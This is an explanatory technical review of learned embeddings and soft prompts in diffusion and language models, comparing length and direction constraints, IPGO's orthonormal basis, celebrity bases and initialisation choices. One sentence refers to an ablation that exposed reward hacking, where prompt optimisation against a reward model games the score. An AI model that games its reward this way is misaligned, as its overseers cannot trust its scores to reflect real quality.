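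Methods that learn more than one vector remain competitive. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NeTI scored 0.408 on likeness and 0.579 on fit to the prompt, compared with 0.418 and 0.554 for the directional method.

In a user study, 96 people gave valid answers to ten questions about likeness and ten about fit to the prompt, each time choosing among images from three methods. For fit to the prompt, they chose the directional method in 66.8% of answers, CrossInit in 22.4% and ordinary textual inversion in 10.8%. They also chose the directional method most often for likeness (43.5%), although ordinary textual inversion had a higher DINOv2 score. One possible reason is that copying the background raises whole-image scores, while people asked about the subject may ignore the background.

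Keeping all vectors at one length also makes them easier to blend. To mix a learned dog with a learned teapot, the program moves along the arc between their directions, and the images change gradually from one to the other. The same procedure did not give smooth changes with ordinary pseudo-words, even after scaling them to a common length.

The directional method still fails on subjects with fine detail, such as a patterned backpack. It also struggles with prompts that change the subject itself, such as "a purple <subject>" or "a cube shaped <subject>". When a prompt contains two learned subjects, they sometimes exchange attributes.

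### Useful vectors that resemble no word

The directional method assumes that a learned vector works best when it resembles a word embedding in length and, through the pull, in direction. Speech experiments that Kielian and colleagues reported in November 2026 suggest otherwise. They compared their speech vectors with real word embeddings in three frozen models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

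As in Gemma-2-2B, the speech vectors in the other two models had low similarity to real words. Across all three models, their median cosine similarity to the nearest word embedding was between 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for real words. Length did not consistently distinguish speech vectors from word embeddings. The speech vectors were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as an average word embedding on the two Gemma models, but nearly 13 times as long on Qwen2.5. All three models could use them, though Qwen2.5 made more errors.

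The speech vectors also vary along different directions from word embeddings. In Gemma-2-2B, the 64 directions in which word embeddings are strongest account for 27.9% of the squared length of word embeddings not used to find those directions, but only 5% to 7% of the squared length of speech vectors. Confining learned vectors to these directions would therefore remove most of the speech vectors' squared length.

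Kielian and colleagues also tried fixing the length of the vectors. On Qwen2.5, whose word embeddings have an average length of 1.03, fixing the length at 1 gave 5.61% of words wrong, compared with 4.30% for a single length that training could adjust. The fixed-length version also fixed the length of the vectors going into the trained layer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the length of the language model's input vectors.

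### Moving soft prompts between models

All language models have embeddings for many of the same words, so an obvious way to translate learned vectors for another model is to fit a matrix that maps the first model's word embeddings to the second's, then apply it to the learned vectors.

Word embeddings translated from one language model to another can work well if they have the right length as well as the right direction. Kielian and colleagues replaced the embeddings of 82,663 shared tokens in Gemma-3-4B with embeddings translated from Qwen3-4B. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, the model scored 77.5%, compared with 78.7% before the change. When the translated vectors had the same directions but a length of 1, about a fiftieth of the usual length in Gemma-3, the score fell to 52.1%, close to guessing.

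A translated word's nearest neighbour was a poor guide to whether the word still worked. A second kind of matrix, limited to rotations, put 97.6% of the translated words closest to the correct word in the new model, but the PIQA score was only 53.9%.

Translating speech vectors through words failed. None of the 113 configurations fitted only on words or text produced a usable transcript, and each of the 628,167 decoded recordings had at least half its words wrong. Some maps failed even though they moved the speech vectors close to real words, with nearest-word similarities of 0.42 to 0.63, in or near the range of real words. In the case the researchers examined in detail, the translated vectors landed among Gemma-3's word embeddings, while the speech vectors that Gemma-3 can transcribe lie well away from them.

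The matrix worked reliably only with speech encoders whose outputs had been used to fit it. When Kielian and colleagues fitted it on the outputs of a speech layer trained for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B transcribed clean recordings with 3.22% of words wrong, compared with 3.24% for the same layer in its original model. With a different speech encoder, the same matrix failed completely in 14 of 16 tests and worked only partly in the other two. A matrix fitted on the outputs of both encoders worked for both. Such a matrix saves little work, because fitting it requires paired recordings and transcripts and a backward pass through the new model, as training a new speech layer would.

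Even two speech layers for the same encoder, trained from the same starting values with different optimisers, gave noticeably different vectors. The cosine similarity between their vectors for the same slice of audio was 0.61 with the Whisper-Small encoder and 0.72 with Moonshine-Base, although the two layers transcribed about equally well. A matrix fitted on one layer produced more errors when applied to the other layer's vectors, with 40.5% of words wrong instead of 3.2% for Whisper-Small and 6.5% instead of 4.3% for Moonshine-Base.

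These failures may not extend to ordinary soft prompts trained for a task. Kielian and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers transferred task prompts to another model using linear maps fitted on shared word embeddings. Task prompts often start from real words, and some keep those words as their nearest neighbours.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings mostly concern different uses. A pseudo-word has to combine with whatever words the user puts around it, and the scores that improve when its length stays normal measure fit to the prompt. A speech vector only has to deliver its content in a fixed template for a single task. Kielian and colleagues tested only transcription, so their results don't show whether a long vector could also work in an open-ended instruction.

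The likeness scores in the textual inversion experiments support this reading. Pseudo-words with long vectors often reproduced the subject as well as those with short vectors, or better. The excess length hurt results when the prompt specified a change.

Unlike CLIP, Qwen2.5 does not add position vectors to its input, so a long vector can't lose its position as it can in CLIP. Also, 13 times the normal length is much less than 50 times.

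The results on direction conflict. In the textual inversion experiments, pulling a vector towards a class word improved editability, but in the speech experiments, moving vectors towards familiar directions destroyed them. Forcing the direction makes sense when the vector should share most of its meaning with an existing word, as the vector for a particular dog should with "dog", but no word corresponds in this way to a fiftieth of a second of speech.

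A vector that must work inside ordinary sentences should stay near the average length of the model's own embeddings. For a vector used alone, that average is a good starting value, which training can then adjust. Kielian and colleagues initialized their speech layers this way.

### Softer limits: penalties, priors and consistency

Fixing the length exactly is the strictest option. A softer one is a penalty that applies only above a threshold. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, who teach a frozen language model new words from example answers, added this term to their training loss:

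0.1 × max(‖e‖ − 1, 0)

where e is the new word's embedding. An embedding of length 0.8 costs nothing, and one of length 3 costs 0.2. The threshold suits their model, Gemma-3-4B, whose stored word embeddings are about 1 long before the model multiplies them by a constant of about 50. In a model like CLIP it would allow embeddings more than twice the average length.

Each new word stood for a trait, such as flattery or answering in one sentence. A score of 0% means the model answered as it normally does, and 100% means it showed the trait as strongly as the training examples did. The table gives averages over five traits.

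| Request | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording from training | 94% | 106% |
| One new word, several wordings | 96% | 105% |
| One new word, negated | 89% | 91% |
| Two new words together | 76% | 54% |
| Two new words, one negated | 76% | 89% |
| Average | 86% | 89% |

The average gain is small, and part of it comes from overshooting the training examples. The fall from 76% to 54% for two words together is more surprising, because shorter vectors should combine better if excess length stops a vector from combining with its context. The penalty did help when one of the two words was negated, so the results are mixed. Hewitt and colleagues offer no explanation, and five traits on one model are too few to settle the question.

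A Gaussian prior replaces the threshold with a gradual pull. Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar (2026), in *ProCAP*, learn a mean μ and a spread σ for every coordinate of a prompt vector. Each training step draws a new vector,

P = μ + σ ⊙ ε

where ε is random noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. After training, the model uses μ alone. The noise means that vectors near μ have to work too, so training cannot settle on a solution that depends on exact values. A penalty then measures how far the learned distribution is from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one coordinate it is

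½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

with a weight of 0.00001. A further penalty of 0.000001 × μ² also pulls the means towards zero, at a fifth of the strength.

This prior bears little relation to where word embeddings lie. A random draw from it with 512 coordinates, the width of the text encoder that Abbas and colleagues used, has a length of about 22.6, similar to the lengths of the inflated pseudo-words in textual inversion. The small weights keep the means from growing too large but do not move them towards real embeddings.

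Abbas and colleagues tested the method on image recognition rather than generation. CLIP recognises a picture by comparing its vector with the text vectors for a list of class names, and the learned prompts go into both its image and text encoders. Training used 16 labelled pictures for each of half the classes, and the score balances accuracy on those classes with accuracy on new ones. Over four datasets, the full method scored 84.86, compared with 83.92 without the Gaussian treatment, 84.40 with only the bell-curve penalty removed, and 84.49 with only the penalty on the means removed. Each ablation used a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

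The last approach leaves the learned vectors free to go anywhere and limits what the model computes from them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, run CLIP with and without the learned prompts and add a penalty for each picture:

1 − h·z

Here z is the frozen model's output vector, h is the output with the prompts, and both have length one. The penalty is 0 if the vectors are identical, 0.5 if they are 60° apart, and 1 if they are at a right angle. A corresponding term keeps each class's text vector close to the average vector of descriptions written by a language model.

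Classification also uses a blend of the frozen model's output z and the prompted model's output h, (z + h) / ‖z + h‖, and the penalty applies to this blend. If h is 60° from z, the blend is 30° from z, so the learned prompts can correct the frozen model's output but not replace it.

On 11 recognition datasets, prompts trained without these limits scored 82.9% on the classes seen in training but only 64.2% on new ones. CLIP with no learned prompts scored 74.2% on the new classes, so training had lowered accuracy on them. The consistency penalty alone raised accuracy on new classes to 76.5% and left accuracy on the training classes unchanged. The blend alone reached 68.3% on new classes, and the two together reached 77.6%. Adding the written descriptions raised this to 78.7%.

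This effect is much larger than the Gaussian prior's, though the baselines differ. A consistency penalty also doesn't require knowing where good vectors lie, since it allows a vector unlike any word if the outputs stay close to the frozen model's. It needs a second run of the frozen model and suits only tasks where the original output is nearly right, so it would not suit learning a pseudo-word for a particular teapot, which has to change the output.

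Yang and colleagues also tested only recognition. Among the image-generation experiments described so far, the nearest equivalent is the Null-TTA term that keeps the predicted noise close to the unmodified model's prediction. The ablation that exposed reward hacking loosened the limit on the embedding instead, so it doesn't show how much this term contributes.

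## Orthonormal bases, bounded coefficients and matched averages

IPGO, by Ye and colleagues, inserts learned vectors before and after an encoded prompt to raise a reward score. It builds these vectors from a set of building blocks, and the optimiser adjusts the blocks rather than the vectors themselves. Three constraints apply to the blocks or to the resulting vectors.

### How IPGO builds its vectors

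IPGO inserts ten vectors on each side of the prompt, and each side has its own parameters. The formula for either side is

V = R₂ R₁ E Z

- E is a grid with 768 rows and 300 columns. Each column is a basis vector with 768 coordinates, the same number as a vector in Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoded prompt.
- Z has 300 rows and ten columns. Each column holds the coefficients of one inserted vector, which are the amounts of each basis vector to add together.
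- R₁ and R₂ are rotations. R₁ turns coordinates 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together, and so on, all by one learned angle. R₂ uses another learned angle for coordinates 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, and pairs the last coordinate with the first.

The two sides together have 2 × (768 × 300 + 300 × 10 + 2) = 466,804 trained numbers, close to the total of 468,376 that Ye and colleagues report. These determine 20 vectors of 768 coordinates each, or 15,360 coordinates in total, so the optimiser trains about 30 numbers for each coordinate that the image generator receives. After training, a user needs to keep only the 20 vectors, which take up about 61 kilobytes.

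Ye and colleagues call this a low-rank representation and compare it with LoRA, but the label is misleading. LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters by restricting a large matrix to a low rank. Ten vectors span at most ten directions however they are produced, so only a basis with fewer than ten vectors would restrict their rank, and this one has 300. An earlier version of the paper gives the basis size as 30, but that would mean 46,684 trained parameters, a tenth of the total given in the same version, so 300 is almost certainly right. The extra parameters may still help the optimiser, as the discarded feedforward network did in prefix-tuning.

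### How the program enforces each constraint

- Orthonormality. The basis vectors must have length one and stand at right angles to each other. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal* stores an ordinary grid of numbers and computes the basis from it in a way that always gives an orthonormal result. For a grid of this shape, it multiplies together a series of reflections by default, and reflections change no lengths or angles. The optimiser can then change the stored numbers freely.
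- Range. Each coefficient in Z must lie between −1 and 1. After every update, the program moves any coefficient outside the range to the nearest limit.
- Matched averages, which Ye and colleagues call conformity. The average of the lengthened sequence should equal the average of the original encoded prompt. The program does not enforce this exactly. It adds a penalty of 0.001 times the squared distance between the two averages.

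The angles also have limits, −180° and 180°, but these cover a full turn and exclude nothing.

The paper misprints the orthonormality condition as E Eᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. With the shapes above, E Eᵀ is a 768 by 768 grid built from only 300 directions, so it can't be the identity. The condition should be

Eᵀ E = I

Here each entry is the dot product of two basis vectors, which is 1 for a vector with itself and 0 for two different vectors. PyTorch makes the columns of a tall matrix orthonormal and the rows of a wide one, so the 300 basis vectors are orthonormal whether the program stores them as columns or rows.

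### Why the length has a ceiling

If z is the list of coefficients for one inserted vector v, then

‖v‖² = zᵀ Eᵀ E z = zᵀ z = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₃₀₀²

The rotations do not change length, so with an orthonormal basis, the length of an inserted vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. For example, coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 on two basis vectors, with the rest zero, give a length of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. If the two basis vectors were 60° apart instead of at right angles, the length would be about 1.22. Making the basis vectors ten times as long would make the inserted vector ten times as long.

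No coefficient can exceed 1 in absolute value, so no inserted vector can be longer than √300 ≈ 17.3. This bound depends on both constraints, because the basis vectors could grow without limit if they weren't orthonormal, and so could the coefficients if their range weren't limited.

### What the search can still reach

Orthonormality alone does not restrict which sets of ten vectors a basis can represent. Any ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so one can always choose 300 orthonormal vectors whose span includes them. Orthonormality removes 45,150 of the 230,400 degrees of freedom in each basis, but the remaining 185,250 are far more than are needed to represent ten vectors.

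Limiting the range of the coefficients changes less than it seems to, because the basis can rotate. With the basis rotated so that all 300 basis vectors contribute equally, a single vector can have any direction and any length up to 17.3. At length 17.3, every coefficient is exactly 1.

The ten inserted vectors share one basis. If the basis is rotated so that its vectors all have equally long projections onto the ten-dimensional subspace spanned by the inserted vectors, each projection has length √(10/300) ≈ 0.183. A coefficient is the dot product of an inserted vector with a basis vector, so it is at most 0.183 times the inserted vector's length. This is below 1 for lengths under √30 ≈ 5.5, so any ten vectors shorter than that are reachable, whatever their directions.

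For lengths between 5.5 and 17.3, whether some orthonormal basis keeps every coefficient within the limit depends on how the vectors are arranged. Ten identical vectors can reach the full 17.3. Three equally long vectors in one plane, 120° apart, can't, because they add up to zero. Their three coefficients on any basis vector must also add up to zero, so at most two of the three can be at the limit. The longest these vectors can be is √200 ≈ 14.1.

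The rotations don't enlarge the set of bases the optimiser can reach, because rotating an orthonormal basis gives another orthonormal basis, which the optimiser could have found without the rotation. Ye and colleagues argue that the rotations add nonlinearity and enlarge the search space. The rotations do make the inserted vectors depend on the parameters in a new way, and a small change in one angle moves all ten vectors at once, so the search can take a different path through the same set of bases.

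Together, orthonormality and the range limit keep the vectors inside a ball but allow any direction. Unlike the pull towards a class word in directional textual inversion, they don't favour directions that resemble real encoded prompts.

### Is a ceiling of 17.3 tight?

The answer depends on the typical length of the vectors in an encoded prompt. The average length of about 0.4 that Kim, Park and colleagues found for word embeddings does not apply here, because IPGO inserts its vectors after the text encoder, where the scale is different.

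*How do Textual Inversion tokens destroy prompts?* (2024), a community article on the Hugging Face site, shows the line of code that applies a final layer normalisation to the encoder's output before the image model receives it. The normalisation shifts and rescales the 768 coordinates to have mean 0 and mean square 1, which gives a length of √768 ≈ 27.7. A learned scale and shift then change the coordinates, so 27.7 is only a rough estimate of the true length.

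If the estimate is about right, even the longest inserted vector has only about 62% of the length of an ordinary one. In cross-attention, the keys and values are fixed matrices times each text vector. A vector with 62% of the length therefore gets 62% of the match score of a full-length vector in the same direction, before the scores are rescaled to sum to one, and its value is 62% as large, so the ceiling limits how strongly any one inserted vector can influence the picture.

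Vectors that are too short could cause problems here, as they did in directional textual inversion. Deckers and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion produces corrupted images when the length of an encoded prompt is outside a certain range, but give no figures for it. A straight-line average of vectors that point in different directions can be too short, so they blend two prompts along the arc between their vectors. IPGO probably avoids the problem because it leaves the prompt's own vectors unchanged.

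### What matching the averages restricts

Let μ be the average of the prompt's original K vectors and v̄ the average of the 20 inserted vectors. The average of the lengthened sequence is

(K μ + 20 v̄) / (K + 20)

This equals μ exactly when v̄ = μ, so the constraint restricts only the average of the inserted vectors. For example, one of them can be μ + u and another μ − u, for any u that the ceiling on length allows. The constraint sets 768 conditions on 15,360 numbers.

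The penalty is also weak for some rewards, because its weight is 0.001 regardless of the reward's scale. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, K is 77, because the tokenizer pads every prompt to that length. The penalty is then 0.001 × (20/97)² × ‖v̄ − μ‖², or about 0.0000425 × ‖v̄ − μ‖². If the distance between v̄ and μ is 25, the penalty is 0.027. This is more than half of IPGO's average gain on CLIP alignment in the 900-prompt benchmark (0.044), but only about 3% of its gain on the aesthetic score (0.85).

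An exact match may be impossible. The average of vectors no longer than 17.3 can't be longer than 17.3, and the prompt's average probably is longer, because most of the prompt's vectors are nearly the same.

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) explains why these averages are nearly the same. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses the same text encoder as version 1.5, the tokenizer fills unused slots with copies of the end-of-text token. A prompt of ten tokens becomes one start vector, ten word vectors, one end vector and 65 padding vectors that nearly duplicate the end vector. About 86% of the average therefore comes from the end vector and its near-copies. CLIP's training optimised only the end vector, as a summary of the whole sentence.

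Kim and No also tested how much each kind of vector matters, using 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a picture from its training data. When they blanked out the word vectors, the new images still had a similarity of 0.42 to the originals; they count anything above 0.5 as a copy. When they instead blanked out the end and padding vectors, similarity fell to 0.04 and the images collapsed. Ordinary prompts may depend more on their word vectors than these memorised ones do.

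So the matching constraint pulls the inserted vectors, on average, towards a summary of the prompt rather than its separate words. This could help keep the subject in the picture. The effect would differ in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder does not pad with the end token.

However, the constraint does not reliably preserve the subject. Ye and colleagues optimised the one-word prompt "cat" for aesthetics with 30 inserted vectors on each side. The early images showed a cat, but later ones showed a person, and then a different person. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the number of inserted vectors and recommend using fewer for short prompts. The penalty was also weak relative to the aesthetic score, which probably contributed.

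### What the ablations show

Ye and colleagues tested the constraints on 60 prompts from COCO, with CLIP alignment as the reward:

| Constraints applied | CLIP alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Range | 0.310 |
| Range and matched averages | 0.301 |
| Range, matched averages and orthonormality | 0.322 |

The constraints appear to help as a set, but each one's contribution is less clear. Matching the averages lowered the score when it was added to the range limit, as expected from a penalty that competes with the reward. Adding orthonormality then raised the score by 0.021, but no run used orthonormality alone or with only the range limit. Orthonormality also turns the range limit into a ceiling on length, so the gain could come from the ceiling or from an easier search, and the ablation can't separate the two.

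The large gain from the range limit alone is puzzling, because without orthonormality the limit does not cap the length. It may not even affect the coefficients during a run. Adam changes each coefficient by at most roughly the learning rate per update, which under IPGO's schedule adds up to about 0.04 over 50 updates, so a coefficient that starts at 0.5 can't reach 1. But if the coefficients start as random draws from a standard normal distribution, about a third of them begin outside the range, and the first update brings them back to the limit. In that case the constraint mainly changes the starting point.

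The scores are also inconsistent. In a separate test on the same 60 prompts, the full method scored 0.297, compared with 0.322 in the table. The 0.025 gap is larger than the effect of adding either orthonormality or matched averages. The paper reports no error bars because of the cost of repeated runs.

That separate test examined the rotations and the basis. The method scored 0.295 without rotations, so the rotations added 0.002, which fits the argument that they reach nothing new. A simple scheme that learns embeddings without the basis scored 0.259, almost no gain over raw COCO prompts, which score between 0.24 and 0.26 depending on the category.

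This comparison may reflect step size more than constraints. If the simple scheme used the same learning rate, no coordinate of its vectors could move more than about 0.04 in 50 updates. In IPGO, each coordinate is a sum of 300 products, and small changes in all of them can add up to a much larger move. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each scheme separately.

The test of basis size used 30 COCO prompts and the same reward. The middle columns below follow from the formulas above.

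| Basis vectors per side | Trained numbers | Longest possible vector | CLIP alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77,804 | 7.1 | 0.2791 |
| 100 | 155,604 | 10.0 | 0.2820 |
| 200 | 311,204 | 14.1 | 0.2863 |
| 300 | 466,804 | 17.3 | 0.2872 |
| 400 | 622,404 | 20.0 | 0.2845 |

Ye and colleagues explain the peak at 300 as a compromise between too little freedom and too hard a search. But every basis in the table is large enough to represent any ten directions. A larger basis also raises the ceiling on vector length, so longer vectors alone may explain the rise up to 300. Separating these explanations would require varying the basis size while holding the ceiling fixed. The peak itself is also doubtful. A test of prefix and suffix lengths, apparently with the same 30 prompts and settings, gave 0.289 for the standard configuration. This differs from the figure in the table by 0.0018, twice the difference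 between the figures for 200 and 300 basis vectors.

The attention step in IPGO+, the version for batches of prompts, loosens the ceiling on length because it adds an average of prompt vectors that are probably longer than 17.3. On human preference, IPGO+ scored lower than IPGO when each prompt had its own vectors (0.2764 against 0.2811, over 90 prompts) and higher when 60 prompts about people shared them (0.2901 against 0.2785). The attention step also adapts the vectors to each prompt, which is a more likely reason for the gain on shared vectors than the looser ceiling.

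### A fixed basis made from known names

IPGO's basis excludes no direction because it is learned, whereas a basis that stays fixed during training can exclude some. *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis* (2023) builds a fixed basis from the names of famous people, so that a textual-inversion-style pseudo-word for a new face stays near names the model already knows. The idea came from a small experiment in which the researchers blended the word embeddings of two celebrities. Stable Diffusion still drew a human face, and the blended person could act and appear with others as the prompt asked.

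The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect about 1,500 celebrity names from Wikipedia. Keep the 691 that give a consistent face and can interact with other celebrities in generated pictures.
2. Take the word embeddings of the first two tokens of each name, roughly a first name and a last name.
3. For each of the two positions, compute the average embedding and the 512 directions along which the names vary most. This is principal component analysis, and the directions are at right angles to each other.
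4. Feed one photograph of the new person into a frozen face-recognition network. A single trained layer turns its output into 512 coefficients for each position and rescales them to a fixed length.
5. Add the weighted directions to the average embedding, and train the layer with the usual noise-prediction error.

Training takes about three minutes and produces two word embeddings described by 1,024 coefficients. The table shows the effect of changing the basis, with likeness scored by a face-recognition model.

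| Variant | Fit to the prompt | Likeness | Images with a detected face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No basis | 0.139 | 0.253 | 69.3% |
| 64 directions | 0.225 | 0.106 | 76.5% |
| 256 directions | 0.181 | 0.066 | 60.1% |
| 512 directions (the default) | 0.223 | 0.219 | 81.1% |
| 768 directions | 0.138 | 0.084 | 47.1% |

Without the celebrity basis, likeness rose slightly and fit to the prompt fell sharply, the same trade-off as in textual inversion. Compared with textual inversion itself, the basis raised fit to the prompt from 0.164 to 0.255 but lowered likeness, as measured by a face recogniser, from 0.296 to 0.207. In a study with 100 users, however, people rated likeness higher for the celebrity basis (3.37 out of 5) than for textual inversion (2.55).

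The evidence for choosing 512 directions is weaker. Likeness falls as the number of directions rises from 64 to 256, triples at 512, and collapses at 768. A smooth trade-off would not produce that pattern, though differences between training runs may explain part of it. The 691 names can vary along at most 690 directions, so the last 78 of the 768 can't come from the names.

The names used to build the basis also affected the results. With 350 names, likeness fell from 0.219 to 0.202, and with the unfiltered list, fit to the prompt fell from 0.223 to 0.194. Building a basis requires a category with many known examples, and the researchers tested only people, leaving cars and cats for later work.

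The fixed basis still allows some unusual vectors. *StableIdentity* (2024), a later method for inserting a person into pictures, compares the largest and smallest coordinates among 70 learned embeddings per method with those of real celebrity names, on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Embeddings | Largest coordinate | Smallest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Real celebrity names | 0.055 | −0.056 |
| Celebrity basis | 0.159 | −0.150 |
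| Textual inversion | 0.761 | −0.904 |

The celebrity basis went about three times beyond the range of real names, and textual inversion about 15 times. These figures are crude because a single extreme coordinate can set them, but the difference between the methods is large. Unsurprisingly, the celebrity basis still exceeded the range, since its 512 directions allow a lot of variation and it limits direction more than length.

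### Making a subject's vectors perpendicular to the prompt

Orthogonality can also separate a learned subject from the rest of the prompt. *Harmonizing Visual and Textual Embeddings for Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Customization* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses it with BLIP-Diffusion and ELITE, two systems in which a trained network turns one photograph of a subject into vectors that join the encoded prompt. These vectors encode the subject's pose as well as its identity, so a photograph of a standing dog tends to produce a standing dog even when the prompt asks for another pose.

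Their remedy removes the part of each subject vector v that overlaps with the prompt's text vectors:

v⊥ = v − Σ_j (t̄_j · v) t̄_j

The vectors t̄_j form an orthonormal basis for the span of the text vectors. The program builds this basis with the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the text vectors one at a time, subtracts each one's overlap with those already processed, and rescales the remainder to length one. For example, if v is (3, 4) and the only text direction is (1, 0), then v⊥ is (0, 4). The calculation leaves out the text vectors for the subject's pseudo-word and its class name.

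On prompts that change the pose of 19 animals, this step alone raised fit to the prompt from 0.262 to 0.276 with BLIP-Diffusion and from 0.285 to 0.292 with ELITE. Likeness, measured on the subject only, fell from 0.617 to 0.610 with BLIP-Diffusion and from 0.574 to 0.570 with ELITE. On a standard set of prompts, most of which don't change the pose, fit to the prompt rose by 0.003 or less. The photograph and prompt conflict less there, so the method has less to remove.

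To recover the lost likeness, Song and colleagues run a second generation guided only by the photograph and copy some of its attention keys and values into the first. Adding both this and the orthogonal step to BLIP-Diffusion gave scores of 0.272 for fit to the prompt and 0.630 for likeness, both higher than without them. Human raters preferred the combined method to plain BLIP-Diffusion in 62% of answers about fit to the prompt, but in only 51.5% of those about likeness. They did not judge the orthogonal step on its own.

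Unlike the orthonormal basis in IPGO, which excludes nothing, this use of orthogonality removes the directions that the prompt occupies. It also works against matching averages, which pulls inserted vectors towards the prompt. The methods differ because IPGO's additions should support what the prompt already describes, while a subject taken from a photograph brings in details that may contradict it.

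Song and colleagues also tried removing the vector's overlap with a caption of the input photograph, such as "A dog standing on a rock", instead of its overlap with the prompt. The resulting images stayed close to the photograph. The vector has to be perpendicular to the prompt, so the program must recalculate it for every new prompt. When a prompt contains several instructions, the method still leaves some of them out.

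## Setting up the run and testing the result

Anyone training embeddings has to choose how many to learn, their initial values, a learning rate and a stopping point. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists sensitivity to the learning rate and the initial values among prompt tuning's main weaknesses. Newer experiments give some guidance on all four choices, though several of their results vary a good deal between repeated training runs.

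### Initial values

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, tests soft prompts on object detection. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives an image and the names of the objects to find, and writes the coordinates of a box around each one. The test covers 20 specialised domains, such as aerial photographs and defects in wood, with ten labelled training images per domain.

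The researchers place one to three vectors between the image and the text, and initialise each as the word embedding of a single space. A space adds almost nothing to a prompt, so the model initially behaves much as it would without the vectors. Starting from task words changes the model's behaviour before training begins, and the optimiser may first have to undo that change.

They compared five starting points on nine of the domains. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when boxes have the right label and fit closely.

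| Initial values | Average, nine domains | Lacrosse | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors | 8.9 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| A space | 12.4 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| Random numbers | 9.9 | 21.2 | 8.4 |
| Task description ("detect") | 9.6 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Class names | 9.0 | 13.6 | 5.3 |
| Average of the vocabulary | 7.5 | 14.4 | 6.7 |

The space start scored best in four of the nine domains and tied for best in a fifth, but each figure comes from one training run. When the researchers trained the space start again with two other random seeds, the scores for the nine domains averaged 8.7 and 9.1, about the same as with no vectors, and lacrosse scored 11.0 and 13.2 instead of 24.1. They did not repeat the other starts, so the table isn't enough to rank them. The argument for a neutral start is still reasonable, but there is little evidence for it.

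Over all 20 domains, the soft prompts scored 14.2, compared with 10.8 for class names alone. The best of six LoRA settings also scored 14.2, but it cut the model's accuracy by 35% on a general test of questions about images. Removing the soft prompt restores the original model.

The researchers also converted their soft prompts into text. When asked what the vectors meant, the model mostly returned to the space they had started from. So the researchers kept the vectors in place, asked the model to describe the objects in each training image, and had it condense the descriptions into one instruction. With this instruction alone, the frozen model scored 12.5, matching the best automatic prompt search in the comparison. The same procedure without the vectors scored 12.2, so most of the gain came from describing and summarising the images. Using the vectors improved the instruction in ten domains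 and made it worse in the other ten.

A small text-only experiment shows why context matters. The researchers trained ten vectors until a 2-billion-weight model added or multiplied lists of numbers without written instructions. When they asked the model about the vectors alone, it produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. When they put "53, 93" after the vectors and asked for the task prompt, it correctly answered with a question about the sum of the two numbers.

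How a soft prompt is initialised seems to matter less when there is plenty of data. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts for language models that judge a chatbot's replies. They used 9,615 replies that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each soft prompt had 32 vectors, placed before a short written rubric. One version started from random numbers and the other from the embeddings of a sentence asking for the rating.

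Whether random numbers or text made the better starting point depended on the model. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion weights did slightly better from random numbers on all three ratings, while the two Llama models generally did better from text. The Qwen model was also stable across three training seeds. Its agreement with the human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, had a standard deviation of at most 0.015, compared with up to 0.09 for the smallest Llama model.

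Training improved on the short rubric in all 12 combinations of model and rating, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with people more closely than two commercial GPT models did. These scores are slightly inflated because Janusko and colleagues used the test data to pick the better start for each combination. The start that did best on the test data did not always transfer best. On ToxiGen, a separate set of toxicity ratings, the Qwen model did better when started from text (0.619) than from random numbers.

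### Number of vectors

Prompt tuning gained little beyond 20 vectors on T5, and the best prefix length for prefix-tuning ranged from 10 to 200 depending on the task. In the object-detection experiments, too many vectors sometimes made the model perform worse than it did with none. In one domain, eight vectors cut the score from 27.6 to 5.9. On a separate test with rare everyday objects, one vector raised the score from 22.4 to 25.7, while three lowered it to 20.7. The researchers recommend trying 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 vectors for each domain, where 0 is the frozen model alone.

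Ye and colleagues tested prefix and suffix lengths of 0, 5 and 10 for IPGO, with CLIP alignment as the reward:

| | No prefix | 5 prefix vectors | 10 prefix vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | not tested | 0.281 | 0.286 |
| 5 suffix vectors | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.286 |
| 10 suffix vectors | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.289 |

They chose ten vectors on each side, which scored highest, though ten on one side did nearly as well. Scores in the whole table differ by at most 0.008, while the same configuration got scores 0.025 apart in two of their other tests.

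Ye and colleagues also tested whether longer prompts need more vectors. They optimised ten one-word prompts such as "Man", ten ordinary captions, and ten elaborate versions of those captions, each with 2, 10 and 15 vectors per side. The best length averaged 8.6 for the one-word prompts, 7.5 for the captions and 10.4 for the elaborate versions. They call this a weak positive relationship at best, and with ten prompts in each group, the differences could easily be chance.

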